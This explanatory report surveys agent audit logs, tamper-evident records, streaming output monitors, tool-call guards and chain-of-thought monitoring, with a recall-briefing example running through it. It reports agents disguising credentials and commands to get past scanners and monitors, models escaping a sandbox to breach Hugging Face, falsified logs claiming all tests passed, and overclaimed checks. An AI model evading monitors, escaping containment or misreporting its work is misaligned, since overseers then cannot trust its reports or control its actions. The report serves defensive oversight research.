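Privacy is often a stronger reason to record less than disk space is. A full trace can contain passwords, confidential documents, personal data and any private text a tool returned. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less data, restricting access to it, encrypting and anonymizing it, and setting retention periods. They warn that the records can otherwise become a security risk.

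One compromise is to keep a run's structure longer than its content. Identifiers, times, links and hashes take little space and usually reveal less than the text, so an operator can keep them after deleting pages and messages. The remaining record would still show that the agent opened notice A before it sent the email, and a hash could confirm that the colleague's copy of the file matches the original. But nobody could check whether notice A supported the sales statement unless another copy of the notice survived. Hashes of short items such as phone numbers also need protection, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

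### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for some systems by imposing logging duties on those it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices. An agent that briefs a colleague about a recall would probably belong to neither group, but it could become high-risk if a company used it to rank job applicants.

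In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Operators who may need to show when an agent's design changed therefore have another reason to record model and configuration versions.

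*Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organizations that use the system monitor its operation. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. These fields include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

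For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute observes. A 2026 conference paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. Article 12 does not explicitly mention records of roles, delegation or oversight, so whether it requires them is open to dispute. The paper's practical point is still sound, because a log entry that reads "approved" does not show whether the person who approved the recall email had seen the briefing attached to it.

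Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use a system (text at activeMind.legal). Both articles let other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, set a different period. The six-month minimum is therefore a default, and it does not permit an operator to keep personal data indefinitely.

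Both duties also cover only logs that the organization controls. With a hosted agent, the provider may hold the model inputs while the deployer holds the approvals and the mail gateway's records, so neither could reconstruct the run alone. A deployer who expects to need the provider's logs should agree with the provider on access, formats and retention periods before the first run.

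## Protecting the record against changes and gaps

Someone who relies on a log after a run needs to know whether its entries are unchanged since the software wrote them (integrity) and whether it records everything that happened (completeness). Cryptography can establish integrity with fairly little computation. No calculation on the log alone can establish completeness, because that depends on where the recording takes place and who controls it.

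### A hash chain for the recall briefing

The hashes that identify versions of briefing.md come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any size into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. A small change to the input gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

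*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, ‖ again means joining, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Three entries from the recall run might look like this, with invented four-character values in place of real hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened notice A, with the text returned | 0000 | 5b1c |
| 2 | Wrote briefing.md, with its three statements | 5b1c | e07a |
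| 3 | Emailed briefing.md to the colleague | e07a | 93d4 |

Suppose someone later deletes the sales statement from entry 2 to hide that the agent wrote it. A checker who recomputes the chain gets 41f8 for that entry, but the log has e07a. If they also replace e07a with 41f8 in entry 2, that entry is consistent again, but entry 3 still lists e07a as its previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash from 93d4 to c25e. Anyone who edits an entry in the middle therefore has to recompute every later entry to keep the chain consistent.

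The last entry is easier to alter because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the end of the log.

### What a chain cannot show

Anyone who can write to the whole log can quickly recompute the chain. The new chain is valid and ends in c25e, and only someone who had noted 93d4 earlier could tell that it had changed.

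This limits what an operator can prove with a tool such as halo-record, a small Python package by Brian Kuan. The package adds a line to a hash-chained file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that an operator could delete an embarrassing day's records and rebuild the hash chain. PyPI's *halo-record* describes the package as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is true only if someone outside the vendor's control regularly stores the record count and the latest hash. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering that storage as a hosted service. The package also keeps hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments, so a reviewer would need a separate copy of briefing.md to read what the agent wrote.

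Storing the latest hash elsewhere does not reveal events that were never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sent a third without permission and did not log it. The log, its signatures and any stored hashes are the same in both cases. A check that uses only these must give the same answer for both histories, so it cannot confirm that every email had permission.

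Zhao also constructs a case in which an agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gateway's record reveals the gap but doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the account.

### Signatures, checkpoints and outside recording

Signatures protect against forgery by anyone who lacks the signer's private key. The signer uses that key to compute a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log but lacks the private key can reseal the chain but cannot sign it again.

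Whoever holds the signing key can still falsify the record. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues that researchers should not hold the keys that sign records of their own experiments, since they could then sign whatever they liked. The same applies to a company that signs its own agent's log. Some systems use HMAC, which takes less computation but requires the writer and the checker to share one secret key, so an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given entry.

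Checkpoints protect against resealing. At intervals, another party stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If an auditor had stored "3 entries, 93d4", the resealed chain, which ends in c25e, would not match. Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten without detection, so shorter intervals leave fewer entries exposed.

The party that stores the checkpoints also has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's systems still requires trust in the operator. An outside log service could show different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

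A component that the agent cannot change or avoid, such as a mail gateway, protects against gaps by keeping its own record of what passes through it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 16 to 18 shows that entry 17 is missing. The numbering cannot reveal an email sent through a channel without a recorder, because that email never gets a number.

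### A test with 28 false logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain and an outside log on the same runs. They gave aider, a coding agent's harness, a hash chain over its own log and then modified aider to falsify that log. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a passage the model had not written, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

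Meanwhile, software outside the harness logged the traffic with the model, which processes started and which files changed. Comparing this log with aider's exposed all 28 cases. The missing replies appeared only in the outside log, and the invented passages appeared only in aider's.

The chain was bound to fail this test because it covers whatever the harness writes, true or false. Zhao cites the result to show that an intact record can still be incomplete, but half of the cases were fabricated entries. An outside record can therefore help check existing entries as well as find missing ones.

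The test of the outside log was also easy, since the researchers knew what was false. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs from three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, though it found real gaps in some of them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, did not save 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made. It rejects replies that contain several tool calls or an argument it does not accept, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

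Reading a log carefully is a less reliable way to find gaps than comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The outside log can also miss changes. If the harness changes a tool result before the model reads it, the log of model traffic contains the false version too. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software tests into passes. They caught all 11 cases because the outside log also held each test process's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The recall run has no such number. If the harness changed 12,400 to 15,000 in notice A before the model read it, detecting the change would require a separate copy of the notice.

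Few operators have a second log by default. Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A model from another company also found none.

### Three designs and their costs

Three recent designs combine these methods in different ways. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that approves or denies each tool call and logs its decision. Agent Flight Recorder is a log that publishes hashes for outsiders to check. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) assigns planning, permission, action and recording to separate components.

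| Design | Measured overhead | Assumed adversary | What has to remain secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | At most 0.03 ms per decision | Someone who controls text the model reads; the agent's machine is untrusted | The gateway's machine and keys |
| Agent Flight Recorder | About 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per event, against 0.020 ms and 272 bytes for plain logging | Someone who takes over the agent's machine partway through | Hashes published before the takeover |
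| Proof of Execution | About 2.7 ms per execution | Someone who controls the planning model and tries to bypass the gateway or forge records | The gateway's and recorder's keys, and the credentials for acting |

The times cover different work, so they can't be used to rank the designs. All are short compared with a model call, which took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests.

aiAuthZ also lets an operator delete private data without breaking the chain. It encrypts messages, arguments and results, and computes each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, not from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted text, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. Years later, an auditor could still verify that the gateway had allowed the recall email, but could no longer read it.

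By default, this gateway only approves actions, and the agent's own software carries them out. Its log can therefore show that the agent was allowed to send the email, but not that the email went out. An agent that keeps its own tools can also bypass the gateway. In Kodathala's tests with two agent systems, the model used the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway, which supplies them after approving a call.

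Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches, typically of 100. It hashes the events, then hashes those values in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the Merkle root, remains. To prove that the recall email was in a batch, the operator needs to reveal only that event's entry and about seven hashes, not the other 99 entries. The system then links the batches:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the value the system publishes on a blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the log. Publishing *R*ₜ also exposes a second version of the log with a different ending, which no check detected without publication.

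Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second with batches of 100, up to 100 seconds of events can be rewritten before the batch is published. Completeness is not one of their goals, so the recorder misses any action that bypasses it.

Proof of Execution goes further towards completeness. The model can only propose an action. If the gateway allows it, a separate component called the effector carries it out, but only after the recorder has confirmed a sealed entry. Since only the effector has the necessary credentials, every lasting change within the system's boundary should have an entry. Someone with a leaked password could make changes without one, so Rhodes and Kang treat completeness as an assumption about the deployment, with its own probability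 of failure. Because the entry comes before the action, the record could also include an email that then failed to send.

Proof of Execution added 65.9% to the running time of a single action that took 4.1 milliseconds without it, and 4.4% to that of a batch of 50 parallel actions. The prototype, which ran on one machine, rejected every altered trace in the tests. Rhodes and Kang say this shows only that the mechanism works, since the tests did not include an attacker with a forged signature.

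### Choosing protection by threat

A careless operator may overwrite files, let logs expire or fail to notice that a recorder has stopped. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient. The chain only reveals damage, so the operator also needs a copy on another machine to repair it. Comparing the emails in the agent's log with those in the mail gateway's log each day would catch a stopped recorder. Lost logs are a problem in practice. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of its logs, according to Kuan.

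An agent can be compromised, for example by instructions hidden in a web page, so it should have no write access to the log and no credentials for acting outside the gateway. This separation is easy to get wrong. In the first runs by Dai and colleagues, the harnesses inherited the login details for the outside log's database and could have added entries, though none did. For the later runs, they gave each log writer its own database role and blocked every network route except the recording proxy. If the operator is honest, its own keys are good enough against a compromised agent.

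A dishonest operator is the hardest case, because it may control the harness, the gateway and all the keys. Checkpoints held by a customer or auditor prevent it from rewriting old entries, but it can still write false ones or leave events out. Detecting false or missing entries requires records from other organizations. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that they matched the outside log exactly. In the recall example, the mail gateway is independent of the agent but belongs to the company, so a customer who distrusts the company would also need records such as the model provider's copies.

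Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties already agree on an auditor. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral.

Special hardware can also limit what the operator can change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes a specification for records that link an agent's actions to the software and policies in force. The specification uses processors that encrypt the agent's memory so the machine's administrators cannot read it. This makes it harder to swap the recording software unnoticed, but an operator could still run a second agent on an ordinary machine and leave it out of the record. Keita and Homan acknowledge the same gap in their system for research, which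 cannot count experiments that someone runs entirely outside it.

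## Checking text and tool calls before they are released

A log shows what went wrong only afterwards. To keep a harmful passage from a reader or stop a mistaken email, a monitor has to act before the software releases the text or executes the tool call.

### The decision at each token

After token *t*, a streaming monitor has the user's request *x* and the text so far, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, but nothing that the model will write later. It can let the text through, hold it until more arrives, or stop the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write a single check as

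*d* = 1 if *p*(unsafe | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ) ≥ *η*, and 0 otherwise

Here *p* is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe, *η* is a threshold, and 1 means block. A monitor can run this check after every token, after every sentence, or once at the end. Frequent checks allow the monitor to stop the output earlier, but the early checks are based on little text.

### Why classifiers misjudge fragments

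The simplest streaming monitor is an ordinary safety classifier, trained on complete responses, that runs repeatedly on the text as it grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* with a classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Its macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms, was 92.75 on complete responses and 78.60 on partial ones. False alarms caused the drop. The classifier passed 93% of harmless responses when it had the whole text but only 63% when it judged them piece by piece, while its detection of harmful responses rose from 92% to 98%.

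A streaming monitor can wrongly flag a harmless response because a fragment can look worse than the finished text. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that blocks the words "how to overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. A streaming monitor also checks each response repeatedly, and every check is another chance to raise a false alarm, whereas a classifier that runs once has only one.

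A stronger general-purpose model does not solve this by itself. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a streaming monitor without further training, it at some point flagged 29.3% of the harmless responses in Safe-RLHF, a public safety dataset. Training on partial responses helps more. Adding them to the training data for the team's own monitor raised detection within the first two sentences from 61% to 89% on another dataset, WildGuardTest.

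### Four designs

The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues built, scores each token and stops the model once enough tokens look harmful. If *c*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and *θ* is the threshold for one token, the monitor stops at token *t* when

Σⱼ₌₁ᵗ **1**[*c*ⱼ ≥ *θ*] ≥ *k*

The symbol **1** adds one to the count for each token above the threshold. With *k* = 1, a single such token ends the response. As *k* increased, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%. An operator can therefore choose a low *k* for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

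Training such a monitor requires a label for every token, but it is hard to say which word makes a sentence harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues used a language model to label the sentences in FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 requests and responses. Software then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. The monitor was also trained to classify whole responses, which gave it some ability to predict from a partial response whether the full one would be harmful. The largest version reached a macro F1 of 97.45 and needed only the first 18% of a response on average.

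It scored an F1 of 0.973 (out of 1) on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 over eight datasets, as *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports. Only 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses followed a harmless request, so a monitor can do well on it partly by judging the request. The request would offer no such clue if a web page misled an agent during a harmless task such as the recall briefing.

SentGuard checks sentences instead of tokens. A buffer collects tokens until a sentence is complete, and the monitor judges everything up to that point while the model writes the next sentence. The user sees only sentences that have passed. Yu and colleagues trained the monitor on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra fragments from around the point where a response first turns unsafe. Across five datasets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences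 and flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. Checking by sentence is also awkward for agents, because code and tool arguments often contain no sentences.

FreoStream adds a second check to a fast token-level monitor. When the fast monitor flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about the response as a whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the response only if both checks classify it as unsafe. With GPT-4o as the monitored model, false alarms on sensitive but harmless requests fell from 28.37% to 7.20%. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 17.18% to 12.51%.

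The prediction step accounts for the drop in false alarms, but the drop in jailbreaks came from retraining the fast monitor. Without the prediction step, false alarms returned to 28.71%, while jailbreak success was slightly lower, at 12.03%. The second opinion can only cancel alarms, so it cannot catch anything the fast monitor missed. The model keeps writing while the second opinion is in progress, so an operator who wants no harmful text to get out has to hold the text until the verdict arrives.

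PGuard checks a response as the model writes it, using that model's own hidden states instead of a separate monitoring model. Hidden states are the numbers the network computes for each token to predict the next one. A small added classifier turns the states from three layers into risk scores. The best version for a 9-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 0.860 on responses, close to the 0.866 and 0.881 of two separate guard models that judge complete responses. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

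The different versions of PGuard flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of responses in ordinary harmless traffic. Versions with a running memory of earlier tokens gave steadier scores than versions that judged each token alone. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard reduced the tokens produced per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. It can save computation by scoring only every tenth token, but then up to nine more tokens appear before the next score.

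PGuard's main practical limit is that it needs the model's internal states, which companies that use a hosted model through an API normally can't get. It must also be retrained for each new model. Lin and colleagues tested it only on fixed sets of jailbreaks, so its resistance to attackers who adapt to it is unknown.

### How much text escapes during a check

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and a check takes 250 milliseconds. The model writes 80 × 0.25 = 20 more tokens during the check. If the software sends text straight to the user, the user receives those 20 tokens before the check finishes, and they could contain a password or a postal address. Buffering the text until it passes the check prevents this but delays the text by a quarter of a second.

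The checks also have to keep up with the model. SentGuard's sentences averaged about ten tokens, which take 125 milliseconds to write at 80 tokens per second. A monitor that took 250 milliseconds to check each sentence, one at a time, would fall further behind with every sentence. To keep up, it would have to check pieces of at least 20 tokens or run several checks at once.

SentGuard took 36 milliseconds to check each piece of text. Yu and colleagues simulated the delay this would add to responses averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Pausing the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds per response. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only the 36 milliseconds for the final check, at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the monitor could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait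 for the first complete sentence before any text appears.

### Withholding an exact string

Software can check some rules without interpreting the text. Suppose the confidential file number 4417-9920 must never leave the company, and it arrives in two chunks, "44" and "17-9920". Software that searches each chunk separately releases both, because neither contains the full number.

To prevent this, the software can hold back any ending of the text that could be the beginning of the forbidden string:

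| Arriving text | What the software releases | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| "44" | Nothing | "44" |
| then "17-9920" | Nothing, and it stops the stream | The complete number |
| or instead "0 units" | "440 units" | Nothing |

The forbidden string has nine characters, so the software never has to hold more than eight. Most text passes without delay because it does not end with the first characters of the number. If the response ends while the software is holding "44", the software can release those characters.

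*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a commercial system with a weaker rule: it withholds only the chunk that completes a match. Under that rule, the user would already have "44". If the chunks were "4417-992" and "0", the user would have eight of the nine characters. The rule is acceptable for a phrase that does harm only when complete, but not for a secret.

The weaker rule has an advantage with patterns of unlimited length, such as one word followed anywhere on the same line by another. Holding back every possible beginning of a match could mean holding the rest of the line. Frost's software tracks how much of each pattern has matched so far, because the first word may be too far back to find by searching only the last few characters. In 101,653 test cases, it always made the same decision as a program that searched the whole text again after each chunk. Frost founded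 the company that makes the system and ran the tests there, but the test software is public.

This exactness applies only to the listed patterns. A rule for "4417-9920" would miss the same number written with a space instead of a hyphen, or spelled out in words.

### Holding a tool call until it is complete

A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so waiting for the complete arguments does little harm. Checking partial arguments can give the wrong result. For example, the address "anna@company.com" looks internal until the model adds ".example.net". Once the call has ended normally, the harness has to finish the check before executing the call, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

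*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a guard of this kind. For each proposed call, a language model receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's definition and notes on its effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block", and a block ends the run. The harness treats invalid answers, errors and timeouts as blocks, so a call runs only if the model answers "allow".

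Even a tool call's complete arguments may omit the content that needs checking. In step 5 of the recall run, for example, the call to the mail tool might contain only the file name briefing.md. The harness should then give the checker the file's contents and use the hash to confirm that the file it sends is the version that was checked.

### Results on agent runs

The tests of the Streaming Content Monitor, SentGuard, FreoStream and PGuard used requests and written responses, so they give no detection rates for tool calls. Results for similar classifiers are discouraging. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers built to judge content. Their F1 scores were 0, 9.6 and 26.1 out of 100 on a test set that draws on AgentDojo, in which the user's task is harmless but a tool result contains an attacker's instructions. They scored between 77 and 82 on a set that draws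 on AgentHarm, in which the users themselves ask for harmful things.

A likely explanation is that content classifiers recognize harmful wording, and a call that sends data to an attacker need not contain any. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes a similar point about a command that deletes every file on a computer. A content classifier's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, but the command is dangerous because the deletion can't be undone.

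Guards trained on tool calls do better than content classifiers. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, partly on pairs of synthetic runs with the same history, one followed by a safe action and the other by an unsafe one. They added harmless runs with the same tools so that the guard would not learn to treat tool use itself as a sign of danger. StepGuard scored 93.0 on the AgentDojo set, though its 75.2 on the AgentHarm set was slightly below the content classifiers' scores.

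StepGuard then checked an agent's calls during live runs. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another test with planted instructions, the average success rate of attacks fell by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. The trade-off was worse on AgentHarm, where the score for harmful behavior fell from 22.8 to 3.4 but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

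Other guards tend to either miss unsafe actions or block safe ones. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents TS-Guard, which judges, in order, whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an outside attack, and whether the call is safe. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, TS-Guard passed 94.4% of safe actions but caught only 74.7% of unsafe ones. AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe actions but passed only 26.5% of safe ones.

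Small false-alarm rates add up over a run. If a guard wrongly blocked 2% of harmless calls, and its mistakes were independent, at least one wrong block would occur in about 10% of runs with five calls and about 64% of runs with 50. Ending the run at every block would therefore stop many long tasks unnecessarily. Returning the reason to the agent, as *ToolSafe* proposes, lets the work continue, but it also gives a misled agent another chance to find a version of the call that passes.

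### When each step passes but the sequence does harm

An agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to email suppliers. If it reads the list and then emails a supplier, it can leak the list, even though a guard that checks each call separately would allow both calls. Such a guard could also miss ten payments that are each just under the approval limit, or a number split across two emails, with "44" in one and "17-9920" in the next.

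The emails pose the same problem as the split string, but a harness cannot hold back every email in case the next one completes a secret. It can only refuse the step that completes the harmful combination, as Frost's software does with text, and by then the earlier steps have already taken effect.

Even that requires a memory of the earlier steps. *AgentTrust* criticizes the rules in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting language models, for ignoring sequences of steps. A guard that receives the last 20 steps has some memory, but it would miss a customer list that the agent read 30 steps ago. It is unclear how well such guards catch harmful combinations. Zheng and colleagues give no separate result for these, and say they did not fully test longer workflows, groups of agents or attackers who adapt to the guard.

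A harness can take the whole run into account by keeping a short list of facts, such as which confidential files the agent has opened, whom it has contacted and how much it has spent. A fixed rule could then require a person to approve any outside email after the agent has opened the customer list. This rule would delay some harmless emails, but it would not depend on a classifier detecting a connection between distant steps.

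In the recall run, the list would contain two public web pages, one new file and one recipient inside the company. The rule would allow the email, including its unsupported statement about sales. A guard against harmful content or actions would probably allow it too, since the statement itself is harmless.

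## Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions

A transcript monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's transcript during a run and judges what the agent is doing. It can connect a late step with an early one and compare both with the user's request, which a guard that judges each tool call separately cannot do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which each step could look acceptable by itself, but the transcript made the purpose clear. An internal model built to work for hours or days was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the credential and continued. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

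### What the monitor reads and when it runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor. An action-only monitor receives the inputs, tool calls, tool results and answers. A reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the chain of thought. A full-context monitor receives everything.

In the recall run, an action-only monitor could detect that no tool call supports the claim "I have checked". If the chain of thought contained the sentence "Sales are probably paused too, so I'll cite the regulator.", a full-context monitor would also have a good clue to where the unsupported statement came from.

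The monitor can run before each tool call, at intervals during the run, or after the run ends. Only a check before the call can stop the email. In the recall run, a monitor that ran after every third tool call would check after the agent had opened source B, and not again until it had sent the email. A review after the run can only report what happened, but it can use the whole transcript and doesn't delay the agent.

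### Severity and response

Most of what a monitor flags is minor, so it also needs to rank its findings. OpenAI's monitor assigns each a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity behavior, so the agent's "I have checked" would receive a low score.

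METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ranks incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or shutdown. This ranking helps an operator judge whether its existing controls are strong enough, whereas OpenAI's scale helps decide whom to alert.

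METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalog can include only incidents that someone caught, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones.

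An alert may go to the user or to a security team. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. Users know what they asked for, but they want the work finished. Security staff are better placed to stop a dangerous run, but they need time to understand the task.

### OpenAI's arrangements and the Hugging Face test

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full context, including the chain of thought, and more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming.

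That figure covered only coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on those tests.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use.

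OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

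OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, so an agent could continue for about an hour. That delay is short enough to interrupt an intrusion that unfolds over days, but too long to stop an agent from sending an email, which takes seconds.

OpenAI also found that the version of this system in use by late August would have caught the early activity in the July incident and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad cases it catches) for the kinds of behavior involved. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look different. A stricter test would finalize the monitor first, as Dai and colleagues did with their rules for comparing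 logs, and then run it on new incidents and on harmless runs to count false alarms.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The newer rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure.

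### Whether to rely on the chain of thought

Tests of this question usually give a monitor part of a transcript, ask it what the agent did, and compare its answer with a known label. OpenAI summarizes the results with a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases passed)

A monitor that flags 90% of the positive cases and passes 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

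In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better on a set of 13 evaluations than monitors that saw only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation, from tests on models that pass text through the same layers several times. In selected examples, the reasoning spelled out how the answer was connected to a hint in the prompt, but the final answer left this out.

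The scores are approximate because the labels can be wrong. When OpenAI reviewed some of GPT-5.4's apparent monitoring errors by hand, it found that the monitor had often flagged reasoning that did use a hint. The grader had counted these as false alarms because the hint had not visibly changed the answer.

An agent's actions can be better evidence than its reasoning when the action itself is harmful. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that received the agent's actions did significantly better than monitors that received only its reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to detect from actions, since it can look just like an honest mistake.

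*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed a hidden task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper's main tests still use monitors that receive only the agent's actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what the model is doing.

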